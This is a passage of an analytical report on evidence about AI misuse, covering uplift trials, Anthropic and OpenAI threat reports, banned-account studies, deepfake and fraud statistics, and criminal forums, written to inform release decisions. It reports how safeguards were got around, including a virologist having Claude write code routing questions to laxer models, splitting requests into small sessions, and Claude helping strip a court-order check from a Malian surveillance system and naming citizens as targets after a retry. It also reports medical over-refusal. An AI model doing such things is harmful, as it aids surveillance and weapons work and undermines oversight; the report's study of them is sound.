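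Outsiders can examine a commercial model's safeguards too, but usually only by asking questions and counting refusals. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused routine medical exam questions and standard cases of inherited metabolic disease. The refusal rates were well above Anthropic's reported average of under 5 percent of sessions. Both figures could be correct, since Anthropic's average includes people who never mention medicine. The researchers also could not determine whether Anthropic's biology classifier or something else caused the refusals.

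### Uplift trials in biology

Even a very good monitor cannot measure how much harm the misuse it catches would have done. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether such a model would let a novice do anything in a laboratory that they could not do before.

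*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

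Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval is wide enough that AI could have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters.

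Other results leaned in AI's favor. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

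Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based biology problems than in hands-on laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices such problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, they beat experts working without AI. The design was less clean than the laboratory trial's because 10 participants alternated between having AI and not having it. AI models working alone often beat the novices using them, so the uplift from these models could grow as people learn to use them better, even if no stronger model is released.

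*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests and laboratory work. It also distinguishes lone novices, who may get good advice and still fail in the laboratory, from organized groups, which can give the advice to members with the practical skills to use it. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore reassuring about lone novices in 2025 but much less so about a group with a trained biologist.

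For weapons, the average participant also matters less than the rare one who succeeds. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people in the AI group as a starting point for detecting a success rate of about 1 percent. Even with 100 people, researchers would have only about a 63 percent chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of seeing at least one success. With 77 people, the chance would be about 54 percent, and they would need 299 to raise it to 95 percent.

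Developers' own trials are often much smaller. Before launching Beam, Reflection AI gave 20 novices five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a rival model, because the company wanted to judge Beam's marginal risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives average scores of 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group working without AI for comparison. It offers some evidence that Beam helped novices no more than Kimi did, but two people earned all of Kimi's points, and chance could easily have put them in the Beam group.

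A trial can influence a company's safeguards before anyone has observed misuse. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to the stricter protections it applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the measured uplift as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4, with only descriptive statistics to support them.

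Like other evidence of performance, these trials cannot show whether anyone is trying to do harm. Hong and colleagues used models without their safety classifiers, so they measured the help available to a person who had already got past those safeguards. To estimate the risk of a release, a developer would have to combine such a result with separate estimates of how likely the safeguards are to fail and how many people want to cause this kind of harm, since uplift trials measure neither.

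### Uplift trials in cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned a similar trial for hacking. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* covers 157 participants of differing skill, half of whom had AI tools. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they did exercises in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

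A later RAND test has made part of this picture outdated. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that neither novices nor fairly technical people could solve some exercises using 2025 chatbots. The researchers then tried Claude Code, a program that lets Claude carry out a long task largely on its own. It solved every exercise in the test in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. RAND cautions that such exercises leave out the help AI gives to defenders. Exercises with a known solution also don't show how often the same tools would succeed against a company that is watching its network.

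Biology trials have the same timing problem. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work on August 22, 2025, and published the results 180 days later, on February 18, 2026. The two gaps between successive versions of Fable in 2026 total only 153 days. Reflection AI avoided the delay by running its trial on an unreleased version of Beam, but the trial was limited to 20 people and one afternoon's work.

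## What developers' threat intelligence reports show

Threat intelligence reports, in which companies describe misuse they have investigated, can establish that a kind of misuse occurs, but not how often. Similarly, a doctor's report on one unusual case can establish that a drug has an unexpected side effect, but not how common it is. Anthropic presents the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has found, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse."

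The cases fall into seven areas of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons.

Anyone using such a case in a release decision needs to know how the developer found it, how long it had run by then, what harm followed and what effect the ban had. The table covers six cases from the September report and one, in the last row, from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

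| Case | How Anthropic found it | How long it had run | Known results | What Anthropic's response achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-linked espionage | Not stated | Not stated | Mail stolen from at least eight organizations | Activity on Claude disrupted |
| Platform for virologists | A classifier blocked a grant application | Not stated | No reported harm | Operator back within days |
| Surveillance system in Mali | Not stated | Not stated | A system covering about 25 million SIM cards | Engineering help ended, system kept running |
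| Rocket builders in Yemen | Internal investigation | Not stated | One test launch, apparently a failure | Accounts banned, but the builders kept an offline simulation toolkit |
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Continuing investigations in the region | At least 11 weeks | At least 8,913 articles, few real readers | Agency banned |
| Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Outside tip | Not stated | Daily broadcasts | Account removed |
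| Chinese-linked hacking in Vietnam | Unscheduled search by investigators | Nine months | Apparent break-ins at telecom companies and government databases | More monitoring, authorities informed |

Anthropic rarely gives the duration. The 11 weeks for the French agency is a minimum calculated from two dates. Its sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other on September 11, 2025, and the report covers only activity that Anthropic disrupted from December onward. Anthropic still calls this an early disruption because the sites had not yet built a real audience.

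The duration of misuse matters because developers release new models quickly. At Fable's pace, a developer could release two new versions before noticing misuse that had gone on for nine months, as the campaign in Vietnam did.

### Espionage, virology and surveillance

The espionage campaign targeted governments, diplomats and defense companies, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting that links the campaign to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. Besides the mail, the attackers took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. They chose the targets themselves but had AI agents check whether security products recognized their malware and rework it until none did.

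In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft's threat intelligence team described the same method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. That makes it more likely that the intrusions happened, but the evidence for how much of the work Claude did is in Anthropic's logs.

Press coverage can repeat a company's findings without checking them, and can make them sound worse. Anthropic counted more than 20 organizations as targets in the group's planning, scouting or live operations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described a campaign that "hit" more than 20 government and defense organizations. Someone deciding on a release should treat an organization that was only targeted very differently from one that was breached.

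State hackers were reading other governments' mail long before they had language models, so the model did not add all of the harm in this case. Anthropic argues that it made the campaign faster and reduced the staff needed, since reaching so many victims would have required many skilled people only a year earlier. This is a reasonable judgment by an investigator, but it was not tested against a comparable Russian operation working without Claude.

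In the virology case, the filter stopped the chikungunya grant application, but the ban achieved little. After the operator returned, Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the operator described the code as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit material from the chikungunya research. That material emphasized the functions the virus had lost rather than those it had gained. Anthropic inferred from its existence that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

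It's hard to know what harm followed, if any, since the research could lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus. For a release decision, the case is good evidence that state-linked virologists want to use American models and that at least one filter worked as intended. It's weak evidence that the filter reduced the total risk, since the scientists could ask a competitor's model the same question.

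In the Mali case, one Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360. The system was built for the state intelligence service to monitor all three of the country's mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some surveillance records, but the subscriber had Claude remove that requirement from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted journalists and opposition figures.

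Lakana 360 runs on local machines with a local AI model, so the intelligence service lost engineering help but kept the system when Anthropic banned the consultant.

A ban can stop someone who needs the model every day, such as a fraudster whose chatbot talks to victims. It does much less to stop someone who has already used the model to build something that works without it. The damage then depends on how much the person can build before anyone notices, and a stronger model will usually let them build more in the same time. The Malian case is therefore more relevant to the next release than its modest technology suggests, even though the consultant used an older model.

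Bans also have limited effect on well-funded organizations. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were using to copy Claude's reasoning, those people quickly moved their traffic to another pool of accounts.

### Who gets caught

In its discussion of biology, Anthropic observes that people who openly state bad intent are often not very sophisticated. More capable people can ask for help in ways that look beneficial, and the warning signs appear only when an investigator puts the requests in context. Some may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

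Many people in these reports gave themselves away. Staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers and services that disguised their location, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. The man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts generated his articles with a program called "fake_news_3.py." Published cases probably overrepresent careless people, which would make the typical misuser look less skilled than he is.

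Anthropic's 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions suffers less from this problem. The company searched by period and type of institution rather than starting from a suspicious request, so its total of about 35 research efforts includes harmless ones. This makes the search the closest thing in the report to a survey. But Anthropic could count only efforts it could link to an institution, and it says that "some" had notable potential for harm but not how many.

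A single search also can't show a trend. If Anthropic ran the same search before and after each release, it could see whether such use was growing and whether it was moving to the new model. Anthropic takes its biology cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely get around its access controls, but not that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

One case gives some indication of demand for stronger models, which evidence from older models usually can't. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, with the stated goal of reaching a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed.

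In the other case, Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills to train its own model. Its employees gave up and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. In this case at least, Fable's safeguards deterred the company, though they may only have sent it to other models.

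### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's other main publication on misuse in 2026 reports numbers rather than selected stories, although the accounts it counts were also selected. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that were banned between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because their records were detailed. About 33 percent of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher in the first six months, compared with about 56 percent in the second six months.

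The requirement for detail probably excludes some of Anthropic's best results. In October 2024, before the study began, Anthropic automatically banned two of four accounts that a North Korean group had just created, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. Accounts like these leave nothing to score, so a sample of well-documented accounts overrepresents people who made some progress before anyone stopped them.

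Better detection, which Guru and colleagues mention as a possible factor, could produce such a rise even if nobody changed their behavior. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 600 low-risk and 300 higher-risk accounts misuse Claude for hacking in each half-year. In the first half, investigators document a third of each group, or 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, so 33 percent of the documented accounts are higher-risk. In the second half, they get much better at finding the higher-risk accounts and document 85 percent of them, or 255, along with 200 low-risk ones. The higher-risk share rises to 56 percent.

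Going from a third to 85 percent in six months would be a remarkable improvement in detection, so better detection probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Guru and colleagues also point out that requests shifted somewhat from building malware toward work inside networks the attackers had already entered. That supports their reading, but the requests come from the same accounts, and a monitor that had become better at spotting such work would produce the same shift.

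They also conclude that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing. They support this with a percentage, which could rise even if the number fell. For example, if stronger filters drove away many amateurs, the remaining accounts would look more dangerous on average. The risk score is also limited as evidence of harm because it counts potential as well as actual damage.

The study is more useful as a description of what the banned users did. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used Claude to spread between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. In the year to March 2026, most of these users were still using Claude to prepare attacks rather than to carry out the later stages. A developer could check whether its next model changes that proportion if it keeps selecting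 accounts the same way.

### The November 2025 espionage campaign

In the study, one operation received the maximum score of 100: the spying campaign by suspected state-sponsored hackers that Anthropic had made public in November 2025. According to Guru and colleagues, the hackers compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

Some security specialists were unconvinced when Anthropic first described the campaign. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that the company had made bold claims without supplying verifiable evidence. Outsiders had good reason to want more, because companies that expose a hacking group normally publish indicators of compromise, such as the network addresses and file names the group used, so that possible victims can search their systems for them.

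The score of 100 doesn't resolve this objection, because Anthropic calculated it from its own summary of its own investigation. The September 2026 report partly resolves it for later cases, because Anthropic published indicators for several hacking operations, including the Russian-linked one. Another company can use these to confirm that an attack took place, but not how much of it an AI model performed, which was the most striking claim about the 2025 campaign.

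That claim is much easier to believe now that Claude Code has done so well in RAND's hacking exercises. Anthropic also reports that the method has since spread to criminals and lone individuals, some of whom use attack software that anyone can download. None of this verifies what happened to particular victims in 2025, but a developer that had waited for complete proof before preparing for such attacks would have lost most of a year.

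### What OpenAI's cases say about the model's contribution

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. In the hacking cases it described that month, it found no evidence that its models had given anyone a novel offensive capability. The models refused openly malicious requests, and the hackers instead asked for ordinary pieces of code, which they probably assembled into malware elsewhere.

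Anthropic's September 2026 report sounds far more alarming, but it also says that none of its hacking cases depended on an entirely new technique. The reports differ mostly because OpenAI asked whether hackers could do something new, while Anthropic asked whether they could do familiar things faster, to more victims and with fewer people. The models had also improved greatly in the 11 months between the two reports.

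If a developer promised to stop a release only when misuse showed a novel capability, none of the hacking cases Anthropic has reported would meet that condition. They include a break-in at an airline, where the attackers reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that in October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

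OpenAI's investigators found posts that closely matched the user's description, but hardly anyone had seen them. On one site, the most popular image had 108 views. The model's refusal probably didn't prevent the campaign, which seems to have achieved little anyway. Someone who saw only the refusal would have concluded that it had prevented harm.

In another case in the same report, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on social media, produced seven posts with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Since one model wrote both posts at the same time, OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six posts are a tiny sample, but they suggest that better writing would not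 have helped the smaller account much.

Both companies grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6. Anthropic's September report describes nine such operations and rates eight of them, placing one in Category 1, three each in Categories 2 and 3, and one in Category 4. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic had a radio station and received the highest rating. Anthropic sees these operations while people are still preparing them, and it found that most of the content drew little or no genuine attention.

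In October 2026, OpenAI reported its first Category 5 operation. Its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and a separate Iranian one. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create campaign content.

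They used ChatGPT to make some fakes, including supposedly leaked documents. But they also ran a front organization called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the center published appeared to be original research by local employees. The employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

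The Breakout Scale measures how far an operation spread, regardless of the tools its operators used. A developer that promised to delay a release after any Category 5 operation would have had to do so over a case in which its model was used mostly for paperwork. The developer would need to add a condition about what the model contributed, which is the hardest thing for investigators to measure.

The paperwork was still useful to investigators. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the operators' updates to their bosses provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) likewise drew on work reports that members of an influence operation had asked ChatGPT to write and edit. But people exaggerate when they write to their bosses, and investigators inside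 a chatbot company cannot check some of their claims.

The same problem affects estimates of harm from fraud. OpenAI banned a group that ran a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men, and judged that the group was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The main evidence was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it could not verify their claims.

OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. Such benefits should count in favor of release, but the ratio is probably too favorable. It is likely to undercount scammers because, unlike people checking a suspicious message, they usually don't reveal their purpose when they ask for something like a translation. The ratio also compares the number of uses rather than their consequences, and one successful scammer can defraud many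 people.

### Google, Microsoft and shared evidence

Google and Microsoft can provide a different kind of evidence by describing attacks as seen from outside the AI model. Microsoft's July 2026 account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks is the clearest example because it overlaps with a case that Anthropic investigated from the inside. Google published a report in 2026 on attempts to copy AI models through distillation, which Anthropic says seven Chinese companies used against Claude after February.

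Such reports also help with detection. The North Korean group whose accounts Anthropic banned before they sent a prompt had used network addresses and web domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already published. But this works only against people whose infrastructure someone has already exposed.

AI companies have also found cases through one another. Two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report came to light through outside tips, one from the researchers who track the Wagner group and one from OpenAI. OpenAI began one of its own investigations after a lead from Meta. These numbers are too small to calculate a detection rate, but they show that Anthropic's own systems missed some operations serious enough to publish, or at least flagged them later than outsiders did.

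Anthropic and OpenAI both report that people linked to Chinese security bodies targeted the same exiled dissident, known online as Teacher Li. Neither company needed the other's records to find this, so their agreement is good evidence that the targeting is real. It doesn't show whether the models made the targeting more effective.

### Selection, self-assessment and outside checks

A developer chooses which cases to publish, rates their seriousness and judges its own response. It can also benefit from what it publishes, because cases can support policies it already favors and dramatic ones can advertise its vigilance. Anthropic uses its biology cases to argue for retaining customers' data and for trusted access, and it accuses its competitors in its section on distillation. The cases may all be accurate, but readers can't compare them with the ones Anthropic left out.

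Admissions that embarrass the company deserve more weight, because a company that wanted only to reassure the public would have left them out. Anthropic reports that Claude refused to write one Chinese surveillance report and then, when the user tried again, produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, who had more success after splitting the work into smaller sessions.

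The largest gap is that Anthropic doesn't say in the September report how many suspicious accounts its investigators examined, how many they confirmed or how many investigators it had. Without these numbers, readers can't tell whether the nine influence operations were nearly all that took place on Claude or a small fraction. If Anthropic also gave the date of the first known misuse, the date of detection and the model involved for every case, readers could see whether it was detecting misuse faster and whether misuse was reaching new models sooner after their release.

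Outsiders can check some types of harm much more easily than others. Fake news sites and social media accounts are public, so anyone can look at them. The FBI had issued its own public warning about one scam in OpenAI's February report, in which criminals posed as lawyers who recover stolen money. In one of the October 2025 hacking cases, OpenAI found that an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

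Outsiders can check the evidence least in biology, where a single case could matter most. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries in its five biology cases, along with some of the pathogens and techniques. It has good reasons, since the scientists may be innocent and the details may be dangerous. But one confirmed case of someone using a model to develop a biological weapon might be enough to halt a release, while a fake news site with no readers would not be.

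## Evidence from victims, police and outside researchers

Victims, police and outside researchers start with the harm and often can't trace it to a model. A teenager who finds a faked nude photograph of herself, for example, seldom knows which program was used to make it. A developer investigating misuse starts with an account and tries to find out what harm it led to. For open-weight models, though, outsiders have the only direct evidence of misuse.

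### Victims and hotlines

Sexual deepfakes are easier for outsiders to detect than most misuse because victims, or people who know them, come across the pictures. In Britain, anyone under 18 can report sexual images of themselves to the Report Remove service. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports about images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. A child can usually tell whether a picture of them is real but is less likely to know how it was made, and the figures include images edited without AI.

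The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs the service with the helpline Childline, and IWF analysts check whether the images are illegal. By the end of June, they had confirmed abuse material in 268 reports of suspected fakes, according to *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery*, a notice from the child-safeguarding board ESCB.

The analysts also count AI-generated abuse material found online. IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 realistic images and videos for 2025, still a small share of everything reported to the charity. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) puts the increase from 2024 at 14 percent. For videos alone, *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a rise of 26,362 percent. The IWF counted 3,443 videos in 2025, so it must have found only about 13 the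 year before. If it counted the same way in both years, the number of still images fell by roughly a third.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than in all of 2025. At the end of 2025, still images alone would have suggested that the problem was shrinking. These figures count files rather than people. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators generate large sets of images of the same child, so one prolific offender can noticeably change the total.

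The largest published count of reports connected with generative AI comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main American hotline. It received 4,700 such reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning the data it used to train its models and finding known images of real victims, so the total doesn't show a twentyfold rise in misuse in one year. According to Stanford CIS, a center that studies internet law, Amazon says that none of the 380,000 reports it filed in the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated material.

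Of the 1.5 million reports in 2025, more than 7,000, or about one in 200, concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. More than 30,000 others concerned attempts to generate it. A developer could reasonably treat those reports as evidence about its next image model, but the total mostly reflects how thoroughly one company checked its training data.

### From images to developers' choices

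Knowing that AI made an image is not enough to identify the model, so Kamachee and colleagues searched the sites where people share modified models and finished videos. Users often label these with the name of the original model.

Their account begins in August 2022, when Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0, an image generator. The company had trained it on web images that included pornography, and anyone who downloaded it could disable its safety filter by editing the code. At first, people misused it mostly to make images of celebrities. In September, other researchers released DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image generator what a particular person looks like from three to five photographs, so anyone with a few pictures online could now be a target. A developer that tested the model only as released would have missed this risk, because it came from combining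 the model with a tool that did not yet exist.

OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a comparably capable image generator, four months before Stable Diffusion came out. OpenAI filtered the training data, blocked requests for explicit images and did not release the weights. Researchers later got DALL-E 2 to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make such images of particular people.

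Stability AI's next two releases were close to an experiment in filtering training data. The company removed sexual content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, but apparently included it again for SDXL, released in July 2023. On Civitai, the main site for sharing sexual variants of these models, searches for three explicit terms returned at least 179,345 results for the first generation, 128 for the second and more than 300,000 for SDXL. Users had uploaded 37,075 sexual variants of the first generation and 186 of the second.

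The filter probably deserves less credit than these numbers suggest. Civitai had about half as many sexual as non-sexual variants of the first generation, and about a fifth as many of the second. That works out to roughly 75,700 non-sexual variants of the first and 930 of the second, so people had largely stopped using the second generation for anything. Some Reddit users said they had abandoned it because it could not produce sexual content, while others also complained about how it drew celebrities and imitated artists. The filter may have reduced misuse partly by making the model unpopular, which gives a company a commercial reason not to use such a filter again.

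Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular families of open-weight video models. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40 percent of the search results on three sexual Reddit forums but only 16 percent on three general ones. For Stable Video Diffusion, the figures were 46 and 24 percent. The pattern was less consistent on Civitai, where LTX-Video was overrepresented among sexual models despite being rare on the sexual forums. Wan accounted for 94 percent of the sexual videos on Civitai but also 91 percent of the rest, so its share reflected its general popularity on the site.

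All these numbers measure sexual content, which the researchers use as a proxy for abuse. A search count cannot show whether the person in a video is real or gave consent.

They also read the technical reports for the ten models and asked the developers for more information. Only one developer replied. The table shows what they learned.

| Measure | Models for which developers mentioned it | Detail given |
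|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | 2 of 10 | One sentence for Wan 2.x, an email about CogVideoX |
| Further training to suppress sexual content or resist tampering | None | None |
| Testing whether the model can make sexual content | 2 of 10 | An email about CogVideoX, a fuller account for Cosmos |
| Staged release | None | None |
| License terms against nonconsensual sexual images | 5 of 10 | From one bullet point to two sections |

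No developer mentioned a staged release or testing its model after fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), although fine-tuned variants account for much of the misuse. However, the researchers read only English reports, and developers may have taken precautions without describing them. Alibaba reported filtering its data, but people still used Wan heavily for sexual content. Because Alibaba described the filtering in only one sentence, outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or users trained the missing ability back in.

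Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent this kind of abuse. Grok, xAI's closed model, deliberately allowed sexual content, but in November 2025 its share of the results was smaller on the sexual Reddit forums than on the general ones. Late the next month, with no warning in the November figures, people began using Grok's image-editing feature to undress real people on a large scale. At the peak, Grok produced 7,751 sexualized images in an hour.

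Kamachee and colleagues argue that restraint by developers of open models can still help, even though Wan and Stable Video Diffusion are already on people's computers. They cite evidence from digital piracy, where removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. Small obstacles may matter even more for deepfakes, since many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill. The comparison is convincing for a new model that would be noticeably better or easier to use than Wan, but much less so for one that would be about the same, because releasing it would add little risk.

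### Fraud complaints

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers crimes that the public reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Of about 1.01 million complaints, 22,364 (2.2 percent) mentioned AI, and the people who filed them lost $893 million. The FBI did not record whether complaints mentioned AI in 2023 or 2024, so a trend cannot be measured yet.

| Crime | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | Share |
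|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and similar confidence scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Business email fraud | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |

The share tends to be highest where victims can see or hear something odd. Investment scammers use fake videos of celebrities. In some job interviews, employers noticed that an applicant's lips did not match the voice, or that a cough came at the wrong moment. Phishing emails are among the easiest things for a language model to write, but a well-written one looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The table may therefore be a better guide to where victims notice AI than to where criminals use it.

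The FBI similarly argues, though less carefully, that many victims do not realize how much AI was involved. Victims reported $632 million in AI-related investment losses, out of more than $8 billion in all investment losses, and the bureau treats the gap as proof. But the same gap could also exist if most investment scammers did not use AI.

The $893 million includes everything lost in any complaint that mentioned AI, even if the scammer would have stolen the same money with a script and a telephone, so it does not measure how much AI added to the losses. Some complaints may mention AI only because a fraudulent fund claimed to trade with it. The figures show what kinds of fraud exist, but a developer cannot tell from them whether its own model was involved, because the FBI does not sort the complaints by model.

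### Harm that nobody traces to a model

The victim of a hack usually has less evidence that AI was involved than the victim of a deepfake. A security firm that examines the network afterwards may find malware, login records and missing files, but the prompts that helped produce the malware are on somebody else's computer. In the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, the evidence that the hackers used Claude was in Anthropic's logs. If they had used a downloaded model, Anthropic would have had no logs of it, and the thefts would probably have looked like ordinary espionage.

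Weapons research may have no victims until somebody uses the weapon. As far as anyone knows, the virologists whose accounts Anthropic banned harmed nobody, so no hotline or police force would have heard of them.

Incident databases also miss some misuse. The AI Incident Database draws largely on news reports, so it is likely to include a deepfake scandal at a school but not a break-in that nobody has connected with AI. The number of entries can rise just because journalists have become more interested in the subject. Surveys of victims can reach people who never complained to the police, but respondents can't report AI use they did not notice.

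### What criminals tell each other

Criminals usually know what tools they used, so researchers can learn from what criminals tell each other. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, searched a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 10, 2025 and contained AI-related terms. They closely analyzed about 3,200 of these threads, and one of the researchers read more than 20,000 others. They later extended the search to July 2026.

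The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability, and little sign that AI had made hacking accessible to beginners, who still did better with ready-made attack scripts. Experienced programmers used chatbots for routine coding, much as they might in a legal job. AI made more difference in businesses that already depended on automation, such as websites built to collect advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams. One forum user described answering victims with a cloned voice and occasionally making live deepfake video calls.

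People talked a great deal about chatbots sold specifically to criminals, but there was little evidence that these products succeeded. The makers of one conceded that it ran on GPT-J 6B, an older open-weight model, and did nothing a jailbroken ChatGPT could not do. An earlier study cited by Hughes and colleagues found that 212 jailbreaking services ran on only eight underlying services. A criminal may therefore know which product he bought but not which model he used.

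In January 2026, forum users began using Claude for coding on a large scale. Many announced projects they had finished with its help, then complained that they couldn't make money from them. Beginners still struggled to get anything useful. The researchers advise governments and industry not to panic.

Their evidence also suggests that safeguards help. After late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Some turned to downloaded models, whose safeguards no developer can update, but found them slower and much less capable. The researchers suggest prices as another measure. In 2023, one seller charged $1 for a fake nude or $40 for 50, which customers would probably not have paid if a chatbot had made the images on request. A developer could track such prices before and after a release without reading anyone's prompts.

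### Why the findings differ

Anthropic's September report describes state hackers and criminals using AI to attack more targets with fewer people, while Hughes and colleagues find that AI has barely changed the criminal underground. Both can be right because they studied different people. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, which attract beginners and small-time fraudsters. Intelligence services and professional gangs have little reason to discuss their methods there.

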